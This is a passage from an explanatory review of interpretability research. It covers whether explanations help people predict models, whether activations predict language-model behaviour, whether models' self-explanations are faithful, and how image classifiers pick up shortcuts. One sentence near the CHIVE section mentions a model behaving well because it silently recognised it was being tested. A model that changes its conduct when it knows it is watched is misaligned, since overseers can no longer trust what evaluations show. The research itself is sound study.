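The other version kept these three numbers and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In the first experiment, each of four groups of about 250 people saw one of the two versions, either with its formula or as a black box that gave only prices. A fifth group of 252 had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the groups with a model differed only in what they saw of the model.

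Participants practised on ten apartments before seeing 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's price, saw the actual model price, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The table shows average results from the paper's 2021 version for the ten ordinary apartments among the 12.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between their price and the model's | Error in their own price |
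|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-input formula were much better than the others at predicting the model's prices. People who saw the eight-input formula made larger errors than either black-box group. Each of its terms was just as readable, but few people can add up eight terms in their heads.

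Seeing the short formula did not make people follow the model more closely, as the difference between $155,000 and $151,000 is not statistically significant. People would have predicted prices more accurately by following the model, since the two-input formula missed the real prices by about $178,000 on average, less than any group of participants did. Across both versions, the predictions of people who saw a formula were about $12,000 further from the model's than those of people who did not, a small but statistically significant difference.

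The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured this differently. Participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, then revised their prices. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a model price of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway to the model's price, a weight of 0.5. The weights for the two-input formula and the eight-input black box did not differ significantly. Relabelling the black box as a "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

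### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input formula values it at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how little space is left for other rooms. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no sale price. They also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The formula priced it at $1.19 million, and participants without a model estimated its price more accurately than those with one.

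For the three-bathroom apartment, the average estimates in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who saw a formula stayed significantly closer to the model's inflated price, although the researchers had expected them to be better at correcting its mistake. In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the test on 750 people with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants, and found the same effect.

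The formula showed participants exactly where the error came from, yet it made them less likely to correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment itself (information overload), or that people may have stayed close to a number they had just seen (anchoring). Anchoring could have made people who predicted the model well worse at correcting it, because their guess at the model's price was still on the screen when they gave their own. People who knew the formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million. People with a black box tended to assume that its price would reflect the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower number in front of them.

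In the third experiment, where people had already priced each apartment themselves, the harm disappeared. That result fits both explanations. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, was designed to distinguish between them by not asking participants to guess the model's price. It used only the two-input version, and half of the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people with the black box priced it at $1.32 million. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

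Anchoring on one's own guess cannot explain the gap in that experiment. Overload might, although the formula contained only three numbers. Seeing the calculation may also have made the price look justified, and the warning would have countered that too. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or how they reasoned, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

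The researchers had designed the trap by checking how much the formula added for a bathroom and working out which apartment would expose the problem. This is good evidence that a readable model helps people anticipate failures when they are looking for them, as the doctors were when they read the pneumonia model's curves. The participants were laypeople whose task was to price one apartment after another. A professional valuer might have noticed the third bathroom with or without the formula.

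### Explanations that give away the answer

The apartment formula works for any apartment, but many explanations cover only one input, and some include the model's output. LIME, for example, can display the predicted probability beside its list of weighted words, so a person who has to predict that same case can copy the answer.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests to prevent this. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions about two kinds of model. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The first test had four steps:

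1. Study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. Predict the model's outputs on new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs on the new inputs again.

In the second test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Weld and Bansal use this kind of question as their standard for a readable model. It is easier than predicting outputs from scratch, because someone who knows only that a bathroom adds $350,000 can predict the effect of an extra bathroom without being able to predict the model's price for the apartment.

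Hase and Bansal also made sure that people could not do well just by working out the right answer themselves. The model was wrong on half of the inputs in the first test, and half of the alterations in the second test changed its output.

The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the model will very probably keep the same output. Prototype shows the most similar known example and the inputs that contribute most to the similarity. Decision boundary lists a series of edits that would reverse the output, and Composite combines the other four methods. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. It groups the same predictions first by type of data and then by type of test.

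| | Film reviews | Personal details | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the changes were statistically significant, LIME's 11.3 points on personal details and Prototype's 9.5 points on altered inputs. With 20 comparisons, chance could easily produce one significant result. The margins of error were also wide (about nine points either way for LIME's result), so the experiment could have missed methods that help a little.

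One example where the explanations failed suggests why they so often made no difference. The model classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and participants had to predict its classification of a version that said "teary" and contained several other changes. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't cover the new version. LIME gave only tiny weights to the changed words, although changing them reversed the classification. After seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

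Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people were more likely to predict correctly after an explanation they had rated highly. Asking people whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they can use it.

### Heat maps of dogs, leaves and foxes

In Hase and Bansal's tests, each participant predicted the same outputs twice, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) by using different people for each condition. They recruited 1,150 people online to predict the outputs of image classifiers, and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after screening. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs on seven new images, and repeated this twice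 with different images.

Most participants saw attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier, with the images they studied. Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test because a map might give away the output. They gave one group maps unrelated to the classifier, which showed what stands out to the human eye. If those maps had helped too, the benefit might have come from people paying closer attention to the images.

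The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from the published results. The last column shows only the best of six mapping methods, so it slightly overstates how well the maps performed.

| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Best attribution map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

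The maps helped most with huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background and people could see this at a glance from a map. They also helped non-experts with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, which the researchers chose because the classifier often confused them.

Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where to look but not what matters there. It can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their size, shape or colour decided the answer. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. Three tasks are too few to establish this explanation, but it is more plausible than the alternative that the maps were inaccurate. The researchers scored each method by how much the classifier's confidence fell when they deleted the highlighted pixels, and those scores did not predict which maps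 helped people.

### What a fair test needs

A test of simulatability needs inputs that the explanations do not cover, since otherwise it may measure copying. It also needs a comparison group without explanations. People without maps still predicted the leaf classifier's output correctly three times out of four, which makes the 85% much less impressive than it would look on its own.

The test must also include unusual cases and should report results for them separately. Suppose it has 95 ordinary inputs and five unusual ones, and people predict the model's output correctly for 60% of each without an explanation. If an explanation raises this to 70% on the ordinary inputs but lowers it to zero on the unusual ones, overall accuracy still rises to 66.5%. The explanation would seem to help, even though people could no longer predict the output for any unusual input. The studies by Hase and Bansal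 and by Colin and colleagues both included many of the model's mistakes. Hase and Bansal's altered film reviews also often used wording that no real review would, but their main results do not report the strangest inputs separately.

Many studies do not measure prediction. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies of explanations, cites an earlier review in which the questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Some researchers now test prediction with language models instead of people, as in *ConSim* (2025), but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation.

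### Explanations written by a language model

The 2020 and 2021 results apply to the explanation methods of that time. A language model can instead produce an explanation of its answer in sentences, which are easier to read than a list of weights. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested such explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model, on 28 volunteers. Volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, if the first question was whether *all* birds fly, the related one might be whether *some* birds do. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

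The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Practice may account for some of the gain, since no group tried twice without explanations. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The largest gain in accuracy, from 76% to 82%, came on follow-up questions that added supporting facts. On follow-ups written by an older model, GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%.

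The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped most when they included a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. A persuasive detail could mislead people when it was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

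## Predicting what a language model will do

The volunteers who tried to predict GPT-4's answers could use only its text. Researchers with access to a model's activations can search them for signs of how the model will behave on inputs unlike its training data, and this has worked in a few controlled settings.

### Counting or nesting parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. The training data fitted two different rules:

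- **Counting:** a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.
- **Nesting:** a string is true if the numbers are equal and, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

Every true string in training, such as `(())`, satisfied both rules, and every false string, such as `())())`, broke both. A model could therefore classify the training strings correctly with either rule, and all 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy. The rules give different answers for a string such as `())(`, which has two parentheses of each kind but closes a pair before opening it. Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 such strings. Some models followed the counting rule, others came close to following the nesting rule, and 18 of the simplest judged a string by whether its first symbol was an opening parenthesis.

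Li and colleagues then tried to tell the models apart using only the familiar strings. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which distribute weight over the positions in the input. The researchers looked for heads whose weights separated all other positions from those where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones up to that point. In `())())`, closing parentheses are ahead at the third, fifth and sixth positions. A head with weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.30, 0.05, 0.28 and 0.32 would qualify on that string, because only the weights at those three positions are above 0.2. The researchers called a head "hierarchical" if its weights separated the positions this way, in either direction, on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

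No single-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. Rejecting most of these strings was a less reliable sign of a hierarchical head, since about a third of the models that did so had none.

Much of this could be predicted without looking inside the models. Li and colleagues also made forecasts from the training settings alone, such as the number of layers, and compared the methods by AUC, this time for ranking models that learned nesting above the rest. On a random selection of held-out models, forecasts from the settings scored 0.95 and forecasts from the hierarchical heads scored 0.85. When the held-out models had a combination of settings new to the forecaster, forecasts from the settings fell to 0.54, barely better than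 guessing, and forecasts from the heads fell to 0.73. Forecasts from general attention statistics, which did not rely on any idea of nesting, did slightly better than those from the heads in both tests.

### A sign that is not a cause

To test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its weight evenly and reran the models on the unfamiliar strings.

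The effect depended on the type of head. Some heads always favoured positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the researchers flattened the attention. The more common type switched its preference according to the last symbol in the string. Models with this type followed the nesting rule more closely after the change, so the heads had been hindering nesting even though they were a good sign that a model had learned it.

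Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair with tolerance to painkillers. Such a correlation is enough to predict a model's behavior but not to fix it, because strengthening the switching heads to encourage nesting would probably discourage it. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so testing only those strings would have made the heads seem unimportant.

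In a second experiment, 79 larger models learned to turn English statements into questions. A head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", again indicated which rule a model had learned, although removing the head's pattern changed almost nothing.

The researchers chose both tasks, so they knew the competing rules and which inputs would distinguish them. Anyone who knows this could run the model on one of those inputs to see which rule it follows. The method would be more valuable for a model whose possible rules nobody has listed, but it would also be harder to know which attention patterns to look for.

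### Checking for the usual mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt was correct. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two others. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign doesn't affect the right answer, but changes like this made the models less accurate.

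Their best method assumes that researchers have already found how the model solves the task on familiar prompts, including which part of the activations carries the key intermediate result. It then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer.
2. Copy the part of the activations that should carry the intermediate result.
3. Paste it into the model while it processes familiar prompts that it is known to answer correctly.
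4. Measure how strongly those runs now favour the answer from step 1.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to a prompt in lira. Pasting the activations copied from that prompt into a dollar prompt whose answer is "no" should change the "no" to "yes". If it does, the model probably compared the prices in its usual way, and its answer to the lira prompt is probably right. If the answer stays "no", the model must have reached the "yes" some other way, and that "yes" deserves less trust.

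Under distribution shift, when prompts are unfamiliar and people most need a warning, this method raised the average AUC by about 14% over earlier methods. Those methods used the model's confidence or trained a classifier on activations without considering what the activations did. On familiar prompts, methods based on the mechanism were about as good as confidence scores or slightly better.

Huang and colleagues concluded that features with a causal role predict more reliably than features without one. The parentheses experiment is compatible with this, because Li and colleagues compared many models, whereas Huang and colleagues compared one model's answers to different prompts. A feature that is a by-product of learning can differ between two models without helping to predict whether either has made a mistake on a particular prompt.

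The method works only when researchers know the mechanism the model uses, and they know it for few tasks. It also starts from the model's answer, so people can use it to flag an answer that may be wrong but not to predict what the answer will be.

### A competition on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to test whether teams can predict if a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem would still succeed after changes to the problem. In the organisers' trials with one model, a classifier trained on activations was right up to 58% of the time, while one that used the model's confidence during its written reasoning reached 69%.

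*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), a competition entry, trained probes to estimate from a model's activations how much reasoning a problem would need, and predicted that success on easier problems would be more robust. This was right in 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 for predictions based on the length of the problem's text and 18 for making the same prediction every time for each model. On the two hidden sets that teams could test against before the final ranking, the probes were right in 10 of 14 cases and 14 of 21, compared with 9 and 12 for constant predictions.

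These gains are small, and they did not carry over to a different collection of problems. There the relationship reversed, and successes on harder problems tended to be more robust. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.35, so reversing the probe's recommendations would have worked better than following them. Ishraq and colleagues think this happened mainly because different changes caused the failures. In the competition, models often failed when someone added a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, while in the other collection a different kind of rewriting caused most of the failures.

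### Unexpected answers in real conversations

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the task and decided in advance what to predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four stages:

1. **Sample.** Run a model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, more than 90% of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
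2. **Screen.** Have a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** Have Opus edit the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, run the original model another 30 times on each version, and count how often the behaviour occurs.
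4. **Verify.** Have a language model judge how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and keep only the well-supported cases.

In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the researchers changed "hooked on" to "love", the story remained a comedy.

Another prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

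`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma often stated that it returns 2 to 9. `Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" are misleading because the function does not use them as limits.

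Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in one of 30. This is strong evidence that the original names caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The table applies these thresholds to some edits to the `randomNum` prompt.

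| Edit to the prompt | Wrong responses out of 30 | Change in points | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | – | – |
| Rename inputs "a" and "b" | 1 | −83 | true |
| Rename inputs "range" and "offset" | 6 | −67 | true |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 13 | −43 | left out |
| Rename inputs "upper" and "lower" | 17 | −30 | left out |
| Add a comment explaining what the inputs do | 22 | −13 | false |
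| Show the function without the rest of the script | 28 | +7 | false |

The false claims are plausible because they come from explanations Opus thought worth testing. Many people would expect an explanatory comment to fix the mistake, for example. The researchers took up to two true and two false claims from each investigation, then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not replicate. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

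### Three tools for reading activations

The researchers gave each claim to a predictor, usually the newer model Claude Opus 4.8, along with the conversation. The predictor had to estimate the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- **Activation oracle:** a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor selects part of the conversation and asks a question about the activations there.
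- **Natural-language autoencoder:** a system trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. The predictor can request descriptions at up to 32 positions in the text at a time.
- **Sparse autoencoder:** at each selected position, the predictor sees the 15 most active features, each with a short description.

The aim was to measure uplift, the improvement in the predictor's performance over reading the conversation alone, but there was none. The table gives the AUC for claims about Gemma with three predictors.

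| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did significantly worse with two of the tools. Karvonen and colleagues tried to find a set-up in which the tools would help. They varied the number of times the predictor could use each tool, restored the claims they had filtered out, repeated the test on a second model, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions. The tools did not help in any of these tests. The researchers had little reason to want a negative result, since all four had helped develop activation oracles and three had worked on natural-language autoencoders.

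### Why the tools made no difference

The tools affected the predictor's verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to predict that the edit would have no effect. As a result, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case, a user asked for a small model to power a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. Opus had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't. Opus took this as evidence that the extra sentence wouldn't change the recommendation, and correctly lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%.

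In another case, an autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting for an unrelated function. Opus noticed this from the conversation and estimated a 56% chance that changing the default would affect the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions concerned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and lowered its estimate to 32%. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

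These descriptions may well have been accurate about what Gemma was representing, but they rarely said what caused its behaviour. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing that the default setting caused Gemma to choose the channel, and a list of concepts active near the channel's name doesn't establish that. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the descriptions for explicit statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and it found one for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to the prediction based on the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001.

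They suggest several possible reasons. The activations from a single conversation may not contain the causal relationship, in which case researchers would need to study the model's weights or trace its circuits. Current tools may fail to reveal a relationship that is there, or the predictor may need better guidance in using them. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers deliberately planted in a model, perhaps because these behaviours often show up as concepts unrelated to the conversation.

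The predictor also had read-only access to the prompt and activations. Karvonen and colleagues imposed this rule because editing the prompt would have meant running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess, and editing activations would have come close. The result therefore doesn't apply to methods that intervene, such as pasting activations from one run into another or removing features from a biography classifier. The best achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

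Anyone who can run the model can test an edit instead of predicting its effect. A complete CHIVE investigation cost less than two dollars in fees for Opus. The prediction test is meant to stand in for harder questions that changing a prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. People use interpretability tools on those questions partly because they have no other way to check. The tools may work better there than on ordinary mistakes, but nobody can confirm this directly, and their failure on questions with known answers is a reason for caution.

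### Explanations from the model itself

The model's own account is an easier source of explanations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed judging these accounts by whether they help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. CHIVE's test is of this kind, as was Hong and Roth's experiment with volunteers.

The choice of related questions matters. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, discuss an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The follow-up question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer can understand the explanation perfectly and still not know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

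Mayne and colleagues avoided this by using records from seven existing datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model made a yes-or-no judgment about one record and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its judgment on a similar record that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

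gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it eliminates nine of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models they tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, improved predictions. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or about four to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained only about 5% from GPT-4's explanations by the same formula, though they were people and answered different kinds of question.

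Some explanations were badly misleading. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, though its first explanation had given no sign that sex mattered.

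That looks like the hiring models, whose written reasons never mentioned race or gender, but Mayne and colleagues did not find that explanations generally failed in this way. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 40% more common when the two records differed in education, and no more common when they differed in race or sex. The models seem to have been worse at describing how they used the most relevant facts than at disclosing their use of sensitive ones.

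*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It also argues that tests of whether they are true should allow for randomness, because the same model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question. An explanation can be useful for prediction even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, just as the switching heads indicated the nesting rule without carrying it out.

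The results from CHIVE were less encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations from two models in this way, and neither model's explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. The researchers suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. A heart-disease record has a few named inputs, so an explanation can list the ones that mattered, whereas a long conversation contains many possible causes, and the real one may be something nobody would think to mention. In one case, a model had to choose two television shows from a list for a short story. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in the reasoning it wrote before answering, it cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

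### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answer. They did this with Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Both models improved substantially on investigations they had not seen, including some from a different source of conversations. They became about as good as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

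The training also carried over to a task it had not covered. The task used Reddit posts in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers added the user's opinion to the question, then asked the model whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time. After training, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in only 9% of the cases where it had not. The larger model improved less, and answered "yes" in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

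This improvement does not seem to come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the models swapped. Mayne and colleagues had reached a different view because, in their tests, a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. The two studies used different tasks, and neither result rules out the other.

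Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words would be more valuable, since an explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to ask about. The trained explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made stronger models less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The explanations were specific and confident, but often wrong.

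## Image classifiers that relied on marks in the picture

Researchers were using explanations to find faults in image classifiers years before anyone built tools to describe a language model's activations in sentences. Images suit this work because a heat map can show at a glance that a classifier is responding to something other than the object. In two early cases, heat maps or similar highlights exposed a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to the task.

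### Snow behind the wolves

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to rely on the background of a picture. They taught it to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

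They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

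The change was large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without seeing explanations. Twelve students had also suspected the snow before they saw any explanation, and the classifier's two mistakes gave them a good clue. The classifier would not have made such mistakes on an ordinary test set in which every wolf stood in snow.

### A source tag on the horses

In the second, accidental case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was good at recognising horses, but its heat maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags, because people rarely look through a whole dataset of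 this size.

The researchers confirmed the problem with counterfactual tests. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected a deep neural network, whose heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. Test accuracy could not have exposed the shortcut, since the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

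Their heat maps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the score of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to that unit. If a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive scores of 4 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the original output.

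Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to group them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture in a category.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to those most like it, and use the pattern of links to sort the maps into groups.
4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are from the eigenvalues of the links, a set of numbers that summarise how the maps connect.
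5. Have a person look at each group.

Suppose there are six maps, three bright in the centre and three bright in the lower left corner. If each map is linked only to the two like it, the links form two separate triangles. The Laplacian matrix of these links has eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Each separate group adds one zero, so the jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. Real groups overlap a little, so the first few eigenvalues are near zero rather than all exactly zero, but a clear jump still means that the classifier has several distinct ways of reaching the same answer.

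For horses, the analysis found four groups of maps. One highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag from individual maps, but the grouping also led them to a shortcut they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand. The deep neural network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges, and on photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this border as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

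Nobody had to suspect the padding in advance, although somebody still had to recognise that blue borders have nothing to do with aeroplanes.

### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Medical images contain marks of this kind too. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays as an external test. The table gives the AUC on X-rays not used in training.

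| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

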